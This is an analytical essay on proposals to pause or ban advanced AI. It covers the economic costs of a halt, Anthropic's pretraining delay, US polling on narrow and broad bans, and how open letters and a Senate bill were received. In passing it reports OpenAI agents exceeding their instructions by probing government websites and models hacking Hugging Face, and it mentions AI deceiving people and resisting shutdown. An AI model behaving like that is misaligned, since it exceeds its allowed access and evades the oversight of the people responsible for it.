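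The GPT-2 comparison is a little misleading because it measures the drop in dollars. Better chips probably account for part of that drop, and a strict ban on upgrades would keep those chips out of American data centers. A rough calculation suggests that the ban would slow AI considerably without stopping it. Suppose that each year the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, for a combined 15-fold gain. If the ban stopped only the growth in compute, the same gain would take about two and a half years. The slowdown would take time to appear because companies could first move chips from serving customers to training, and any construction abroad would make it smaller.

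Supporters of the bill offer the export ban as their answer to foreign competition. The sponsors say it would stop a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet". The ban would make moving abroad harder, because a company building in the Emirates would need chips, and American export law already covers many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. But China can make some chips itself, and the ban would not address existing sites or better algorithms.

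Others defend the bill as a way to build a coalition. Asterisk had complained that Sanders put electricity costs and job losses ahead of AI safety. A reader replied on Asterisk's site that the complaint was based on an old press release, that the newer one opens with the safety of humanity, and that a bill with little chance of passing can still bring groups together. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, by a writer who shares the worry about AI, argues instead that the bill would hardly slow AI but could link AI safety in people's minds with weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism, making better laws harder to pass.

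In the Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, Daly judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. People who support the bill may not support halting AI itself. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on Sanders' idea of stopping the technology, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

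### Who would pay for a full halt

A halt would hurt investors first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth depends on the same shares. If a halt halved the price of AI-linked shares and left all others unchanged, the whole market would fall by a fifth. That is only an illustration, since many of these companies have other businesses that a halt would not affect. Rich households own most shares and would lose the most money, but workers with retirement accounts would lose too. Those workers have been able to own part of a frontier AI company directly since Anthropic went public in November.

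Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* argues that a ban on building data centers would crash the AI market. A halt on training might hurt data center builders in much the same way, even if it didn't restrict construction. If AI companies had to use all their research chips to serve customers instead, they would have little reason to order more for a while. Chipmakers, construction firms and their lenders would then lose business they had counted on.

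AI companies would not necessarily lose revenue at first. They would keep their customers, stop paying for training and have more compute to sell. They would lose revenue later, as rivals abroad caught up and customers had less reason to pay extra for an American model. Axios notes that models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, are already closing the gap. A ban on data center construction would instead make compute scarce, so customers would pay more and companies that already owned data centers might profit.

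Patients could be harmed the most. In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, and a halt delayed those cures by a year, many people would die who could otherwise have been cured. IFP, a Washington think tank, also lists new cures, new technologies and faster economic growth among the benefits that a slowdown could delay.

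Amodei's forecast is optimistic, and his company sells AI. A halt would not stop all medical progress. Scientists could still use existing models, and a rule with an exception for narrow systems would let them train successors to AlphaFold. IFP suggests moving compute and staff from dangerous kinds of automated AI research to inference and new applications, which might bring some benefits sooner. How much patients would lose depends on whether the remaining cures need a more capable general-purpose model or better use of existing ones.

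The burden of a halt also depends on how long it lasts. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. In September he hoped for an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would multiply nearly every burden described here.

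These costs would come early and fall on people who would notice them, such as shareholders whose savings lost value. If the halt worked, it would prevent a disaster, but voters could not tell whether the disaster would have happened without the halt. Governments would therefore face pressure to end the halt even if it was working.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI companies have occasionally stopped some of their own work. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company had already paused once in the previous three months, and it expected to need more pauses.

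Anthropic later postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Its main aims were to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend (announcement quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

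Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The two judgments are compatible because Amodei is considering how much the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, and Lifland how much time it gives the world.

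Delaying pretraining by six weeks gains little, mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. During the delay, its staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and use those models to write code. Pretraining will therefore start in January with better methods than it would have had in November, which makes up for most of the lost time. Competitors can also keep training throughout.

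| Activity | Anthropic's delay | Data center moratorium | All compute to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Waits, for one model | Continues at existing sites | Stops |
| Post-training and experiments | Continue | Continue at existing sites | Stop |
| Companies' own use of models for research | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Human work on better methods | Continues | Continues | Continues |
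| Building data centers | Continues | Stops | Continues |

A shorter restriction can achieve more than the one-time pretraining delay if it applies to research and recurs with each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

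Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a voluntary pause is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. If a rule required all compute to go to customers, post-training would be illegal too, so auditors could tell whether the pause was real by checking the company's records.

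The estimate of two to three days is of little use for judging a general halt, because it assumes that research continues. If every company stopped all work on more capable models for six weeks, and nothing leaked, dangerous capabilities would arrive six weeks later, a delay 14 to 21 times as long. Stockpiled data, cheaper inference and newly installed chips would each shorten that delay, probably by more as the halt went on.

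## Does the public prefer narrower halts?

American polls offer only weak evidence that voters prefer narrower halts, though one would expect them to. A halt on all frontier development could cost voters some of their savings and delay new medicines, while a ban on superintelligence would take away nothing they already use. Yet support for halts of very different breadth mostly falls between 57% and 69%. It depends far more on the alternative the pollster offers than on how much the halt would forbid.

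### One ban, two opponents

The best evidence on alternatives comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that polls Americans about AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It recruited respondents from opt-in web panels and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

On a question about a very narrow halt, 82% of respondents agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control over them, and 8% disagreed. Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) agreed at nearly the same rate. But the statement doesn't mention a law or specify who would judge the demonstration, so even an executive who planned to build superintelligence next year could agree with it if he trusted his engineers to control the system.

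The survey also asked about a broad halt, a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's. Companies could build them only after research had proved them safe. Respondents chose between this ban and no regulation, then between the ban and mandatory safety standards.

| Choice | Ban | Mandatory standards | No regulation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
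| Ban or no regulation | 63% | – | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | – | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | – | 78% | 8% | 14% |

At least 42% of respondents must have preferred the ban to no regulation but not to standards. They make up two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters, and a politician who wants a ban would probably lose most of them once a credible standards bill came up. Support for the ban fell in both parties when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation, from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans.

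*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a demand for prohibition. That is plausible, but the wording somewhat favored standards over the ban. The standards option promised guardrails that would stop people from making biological weapons with AI and keep AI from escaping human control. A respondent who took this description at face value could expect standards to provide the safety of a ban. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether anyone can build such guardrails.

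The report also describes its central questions as presenting regulation along with the counterargument. But the three questions in the table only describe the options and include no arguments, such as that a ban might delay cures or that standards might fail.

Support was 82% for the narrow halt and 63% for the broad one, but the questions differed in more than breadth. The first asked people whether they agreed with a principle, while the second asked them to choose between a law and an alternative. Either asking about a law instead of a principle or offering an alternative could account for the 19-point gap, so the gap doesn't show that people prefer narrower halts.

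Two other polls also suggest that Americans want something short of a full stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reported that 80% of 1,690 adults would let the federal government block a risky AI system, a power that resembles a capability-triggered pause. That result probably overstates support for such a pause, because the question assumed that the system was risky, which a company would dispute.

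### Superhuman AI and expert-level AI

A survey sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter on pausing AI, comes closer to testing breadth. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) told respondents that expert-level AI performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and that superhuman AI significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definition of superhuman AI is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. A ban that started at expert level would be broader than a ban on superhuman AI alone.

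The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions and 57% opposed developing expert-level AI.

| View | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Wait until it is safe and controllable | 34% | 40% |
| Total against developing it now | 64% | 57% |

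The narrower halt was therefore 7 points more popular. Bryson Gillette adds that 18% of the people who opposed superhuman AI were ambivalent about expert-level AI or favored it. This group is about 12% of all adults, and a campaign might win them over by limiting its demands to superhuman AI. The lead is smaller than 12 points because a few people objected only to expert-level AI.

Even the 7 points may not be due to breadth alone. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. They also read that superhuman AI might arrive within months or weeks of expert-level AI. Some may have reacted to the stronger warning.

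The lead nearly disappeared among respondents who scored highest on Bryson Gillette's 16 questions about what AI can already do.

| Knowledge of AI | Share of sample | Against superhuman AI now | Against expert-level AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 72% | 71% |
| Moderate | 61% | 64% | 58% |
| Low | 15% | 49% | 45% |

One would expect this pattern if a narrow ban loses its advantage as voters learn more. But the test measured knowledge of AI's abilities, not of how inspectors would enforce a ban. Respondents also got credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score may partly reflect alarm. And because there were only about 480 high scorers, the true gap in that group could easily be several points.

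The same survey found that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Support for a ban on superhuman AI was the same, although the pause is a much broader halt. This match may not mean much, because 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% of adults must have supported both the pause and slow development. They may have wanted a pause first and regulation afterward, but many were probably just expressing a wish for caution.

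### Separate questions about slowing, banning and data centers

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes toward AI, asked about several halts separately in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. The percentages below come from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The average scores, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), come from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025).

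| Proposal | Support | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71% | 4.90 |
| A six-month pause on AI development | 69% | – |
| A global ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% | 4.64 |
| A ban on developing smarter-than-human artificial general intelligence | 63% | 4.66 |

People were as willing to ban the data centers as to ban the AI itself. The data center ban is broader in practice, because a data center of that size can also do a great deal of ordinary work. But the question mentioned only the feared use, so respondents may not have considered what else they would be giving up.

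The six-month pause would have stopped the most work, yet it was 6 points more popular than the ban on smarter-than-human AI, which had no end date. Voters may care about a halt's length at least as much as its breadth. The pause had also been in the news that spring because of the open letter, so familiarity may have increased its support.

Bullock and colleagues also found that support for slowing AI and support for banning advanced AI had a correlation of 0.64. The best predictor of both was how dangerous people thought AI was. After adjusting for trust and demographics, people one standard deviation more worried than average scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and about 0.6 higher on support for bans. Most people seem to have a general attitude toward restricting AI and apply it to whichever restriction the pollster describes.

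### How the wording inflates support

Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads to them. The AIMS survey allows a rough check for this because it included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose". While 71% agreed with the first statement, 37% agreed with the second, for a total of 108%.

On a seven-point scale, a consistent person's answers to the two statements should add up to 8. The actual averages, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30, so the habit of agreeing added roughly 0.15 points to each answer. That is too little to create a majority by itself. The habit should also raise agreement with narrow and broad bans about equally, as long as both questions have the same format. It matters more when someone compares an agree-or-disagree question, like the one that produced 82%, with a choice between two policies.

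The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, also used agree-or-disagree statements. 69% agreed and 9% disagreed that development of superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on its safety and there is strong public support. 24% weren't sure, compared with 14% for a statement that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down.

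In the same poll, 76% agreed that AI must not be able to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A ban on these abilities was more popular than a ban on superintelligence, which is encouraging for politicians who would rather regulate its precursors. But the statement listed all four abilities together, and including the weapons item may have increased support for the other three, since almost everyone opposes giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

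The word "until" also affects the answers to these questions, because it allows people who want superintelligence eventually to agree with people who never want it. In the 2025 survey, fewer than half of those who opposed developing superhuman AI now would have ruled it out forever. A permanent ban might lose the support of some of the others, even though it covers the same systems.

A poll without the word "until" found lower support. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters from late September 2026. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% of respondents opposed companies building it. But the question was about companies' conduct, so some of the 58% may not want a law against building it.

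### The poll on the Sanders bill

In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

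Since the question combined the two measures, people who liked only one had to accept or reject both. The result therefore can't show whether the pause reduced support for the bill. The 68% support is almost the same as the 69% for prohibiting superintelligence alone in February, which suggests that the pause lost the bill little support. But opposition was 25%, compared with 9% in February, and far fewer people were undecided. The pause may have turned some of the undecided into opponents, or people may have made up their minds during a summer of alarming news about AI.

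The table puts the main results together, with the halts arranged roughly from narrow to broad.

| What the halt would stop | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, until scientists broadly agree it is safe | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 69% |
| Superhuman AI, until it is safe or forever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |
| Smarter-than-human AI, with no end date | *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | 63% |
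| Expert-level AI, until it is safe or forever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 57% |
| Superintelligence permanently and advanced AI temporarily | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, September 2026 | 68% |
| Advanced AI, until it is safe | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |
| Anything more powerful than today's AI, if the alternative is no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
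| Anything more powerful than today's AI, if the alternative is mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

Support doesn't fall steadily as the proposed halts get broader. The surveys differ in their samples, dates and questions, and these differences could hide a real preference for narrow halts. A very strong preference should still be visible, but the only sharp drop in support comes from changing the alternative offered to respondents.

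### Data centers

Opposition to data centers also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they would allow new data centers in their community. When the alternative to keeping them out was a center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep them out and 21% to allow them. When the center came with guardrails on its AI systems, 38% chose to keep them out and 47% to allow them.

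The guardrails included safety rules and job protections, such as retraining for workers. Some of the people who changed their answers may have cared about jobs and had no strong view on AI safety.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), a press release, overstates the result. It describes majority support for data centers with guardrails, but the figure is 47%, a plurality. It also says majorities of both parties would accept such a center, but both options in that question allowed the data center. When people could refuse it, 54% of Republicans chose the regulated center, while Democrats split evenly, with 44% choosing it and 44% refusing.

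The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that the share of Americans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% in the spring of 2026 to 61% in the summer, while support fell from 21% to 14%. The center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that 1,241 of the 1,320 adults in the summer survey had also answered in the spring, so the increase is probably due to people changing their minds rather than to a change in who took part.

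As people turned against data centers, their views on regulating AI and on how AI will affect the country hardly changed. Their opposition probably came from something else, perhaps electricity bills or noise. Backers of a national moratorium therefore can't assume that these people support a halt to AI, since some may be happy for companies to build the same data center in another state.

### Would support survive a cost?

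The polls seldom mention the downsides of a halt. *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025), a statement from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, cites a Gallup finding that 80% of Americans want the government to prioritize AI safety even if that slows development. But most Americans wouldn't regard slower development as a downside. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research center. Of 2,140 adults drawn from a random sample, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

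The 2025 survey offers a slightly better test because respondents considered the benefits of advanced AI as well as the risks. Although 83% of respondents said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, 57% opposed developing it now. At least 40% of adults must therefore have recognized a large benefit and still been willing to wait for it.

However, respondents had also read about the risks, and they didn't have to weigh the drawbacks of waiting. Support could be quite different if a question mentioned a fall in the value of retirement accounts, or a specific cancer treatment arriving five years late. Mentioning these drawbacks should reduce support most for a broad halt, because a ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep improving the models that might find the treatment.

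### Competition with China

A voter might support a worldwide halt but oppose one that only Americans obey. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option didn't include the possibility of China pulling ahead, so the poll made caution look less risky than it may be.

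The Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reports a similar ranking. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. However, people could call every goal important without having to choose between them.

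In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 59% of adults said competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 64% opposed developing it now. At least 23% therefore accepted the argument from competition but still opposed developing it now.

The AI Policy Institute attached a warning about China to one question. It asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and told respondents that opponents feared this would slow American progress while adversaries like China continued without restrictions. 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Among Republicans, the split was 49% to 33%. Mandatory safety tests within the United States were supported by 71% and opposed by 13%, in a question that didn't mention China among the objections. The China warning may explain some of the 16-point difference in support, but so may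 distrust of foreign governments, which the question about shared standards also raised.

That distrust follows party lines. In a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently, and independents split evenly. A politician could have wide support for a halt and still struggle to win support for the treaty that would make other countries observe it.

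A warning about China should reduce support for a broad halt more than for a narrow one, because stopping all frontier work puts a country behind at once, while banning only superintelligence gives up nothing until somebody is close to building it. These polls don't test that prediction, since none of them measures support for a specific halt and then measures it again on the assumption that China refuses to join.

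### Does support move votes?

Legislators care more about what will change how people vote than about what people will agree to in a poll. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

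Twenty-five percent of voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did rank it. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to rank AI as a top issue, at about 7% compared with 6%. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but they would have to be far off to change the conclusion.

Jain warns that opinion can move quickly once a danger stops being theoretical. He compares AI to abortion, where polls taken before the end of Roe v. Wade gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans. The survey also came before the resignations and warnings of September 2026, which may have made AI a more pressing issue.

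Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% thought neither party would do a good job. A candidate who backed a halt could not rely on their party's reputation on the issue to win support for it.

Data centers may be an exception. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers were a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. Common Dreams attributes William Lawrence's victory in a Michigan Democratic House primary partly to voters' fears about data centers. Lawrence wants to pause both data center construction and AI model development.

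If data centers are what move votes, the narrowest halt, a ban on superintelligence, may not have the most politically useful support. More people might agree with it in a poll, but a ban on data centers might decide more people's votes, because nobody has seen superintelligence, while a data center may be going up on a voter's street.

### An experiment that varies breadth alone

In each of these surveys, the questions differ in more than breadth. All the respondents were also American, so the surveys are a poor guide to opinion in Europe or China.

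A better experiment would randomly assign each person to read about one halt, either a ban on superintelligence or a ban on all frontier development. Both bans would have the same duration, penalties and participating countries, and their descriptions would be equally long and alarming. Everyone would choose between the ban they read about and the same alternative. The pollster could also test a compute cap and a capability-triggered pause.

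Such an experiment would be affordable. Suppose the true levels of support are 64% for the narrow halt and 57% for the broad one, as in the 2025 survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.07² ≈ 760 people.

Two groups would therefore take about 1,500 people, and all four halts about 3,000.

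To test whether the narrow ban would keep any lead once people understand enforcement, half of each group should first read a short account of what inspectors would do, such as registering chips, visiting data centers and checking how companies use their models. Detecting the complete loss of a 7-point lead would take about 1,520 people in each of the four resulting groups, or roughly 6,100 in all. The total would be closer to 10,000 if weighting the answers to match the population reduced precision as much as it did in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey.

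The pollster should also vary the alternative to a ban. A narrow ban might do much better than a broad one when each is compared with no regulation, yet lose to mandatory standards by just as much as the broad one does. Campaigners would then gain little by narrowing their demands unless they also persuaded voters that standards alone would not keep AI under control.

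## Do narrower halts win more support from politicians and AI companies?

Nobody has run such an experiment on politicians or executives, but we can look at what they have signed and sponsored. AI companies have endorsed measures that restrict nothing for now, even when the measures could restrict a lot later. Politicians have been most willing to stop new data centers, which is one of the least targeted halts proposed.

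### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the signers wanted a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how to verify it, and that they wanted governments to impose one if companies refused. The first signers listed by The Decoder include Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but only three researchers from DeepMind. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support the letter, but Emad Mostaque, the co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed it.

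More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) six months after its release that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected them to stop.

Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on AI risk, TIME reported. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for a halt. The executives probably did not sign the letter because it called for a pause. Timing is an unlikely explanation, since both texts appeared in the same spring. This evidence only contrasts a broad halt with no halt, so it doesn't show whether a narrower halt would win more support.

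The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 fell between the two. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, lists signers including five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, signed alongside Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. Hardin lists no head of a leading AI company.

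Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but its opponents disagreed. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a world body with dangerous powers. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone defined "child" or "labor". Ball thought child labor laws were far easier to put into practice.

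Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the signers had called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. He objected to the word "until" because he could not see how existing research could continue while developers waited for proof of safety. The word probably raises support in polls, but Ball was thinking about what a regulator would have to do, and the conditional ban seemed broader to him than a permanent one.

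Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, did sign the third letter, Pacing the Frontier. Employees of frontier AI companies published it on July 28, 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signers by August 2. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

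| Statement | Request | Would it restrict work at once? | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Train nothing beyond GPT-4 for six months | Yes | None signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | No | All three signed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Only if a company was close | None on Hardin's list |
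| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop the tools to slow down | No | Amodei signed |

Pacing the Frontier therefore calls for the tools to impose a halt rather than for a halt itself. Governments could use these tools to slow every frontier company at once, so the restriction might be very broad. The letter gives no date or trigger for using them, which let people with nearly opposite aims sign it. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

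### What else changed between 2023 and 2026

The signers of the third letter had reasons for alarm that nobody had in 2023. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. A month earlier, Anthropic had published research showing that its models wrote most of the company's new code. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that before the hack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, but afterward he thought OpenAI might have to stop work to fix its models. Someone whose views changed that much in a month might also have signed a stronger letter.

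Signers also had different amounts to lose. Most of the prominent signers in 2023 were professors and business leaders who would not have had to stop any work of their own. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The signers in 2026 worked for the companies that a slowdown would affect, and some seem to have worried about the consequences of signing. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous.

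An employer's approval probably made signing easier. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. The staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn, but that doesn't explain a threefold difference. Anthropic may also employ more people who worry about AI.

The letter was easy for the companies to support because it left the work to governments and didn't require any of them to change their plans. Executives' main objection to a real pause is that rivals would carry on. In July, Axios described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk going first. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Executives like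 Hassabis therefore find a halt easier to accept when it is broader, in the sense of covering more companies and countries.

Even then, their support has limits. Four days before Pacing the Frontier, 235 companies led by Microsoft published a letter defending open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Willison interprets it as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting them. OpenAI also signed this letter, so it backed tools for slowing the whole frontier while helping to defend the models that would be hardest to slow, because nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

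Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the employees had gotten so many signatures by understating the danger. He objected that better security and oversight would be useless against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is milder than the situation warrants, but thinks a much stronger one would have lost signers. He now regrets welcoming the 2023 letter, because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who warned about AI. If he is right, a failed demand for a broad halt can make it harder to win a narrow one later.

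### How Congress received the superintelligence ban

Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Reports on the introduction of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act name no sponsor besides him and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, ‘slow it down’’* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer.

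Some people who fear superintelligence praised the bill without endorsing it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call.

A week before the bill was introduced, the Alliance and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups warned of plausible "existential risks to humanity", but they asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and room for states to go further, rather than a ban. The signers included the Future of Life Institute, which had organized both the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The groups described their demands as a minimum, so some may also want a ban, but they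 chose to press senators for standards even though a proposed ban had already been announced.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, made a similar choice. He signed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025, and a year later he helped write the SAFE AI Act, which would regulate frontier models without banning superintelligence outright. Even Casar has since named a narrower bill, against recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

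None of this shows how much support a ban on superintelligence alone would get. The Sanders bill also pauses advanced AI and outlaws precursor traits that current models may already have, so a legislator who wanted only the narrow ban would have good reason not to support the bill.

### The case against bans and the sponsors' replies

Daniel Castro, president of the Washington technology think tank ITIF, called the bill "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced it (ITIF 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. He wanted safety research to continue alongside development. He also argued that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would give China the lead without removing the danger.

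Castro's argument is mostly about the pause. He objects to "banning advances in artificial intelligence" and does not discuss whether anyone should build superintelligence. This was easy to do because Sanders and Casar put a broad pause in the same bill as the ban. But Krishnan had reacted similarly to the 2025 statement, which contained no pause, so opponents might call even the narrowest ban an attack on all AI.

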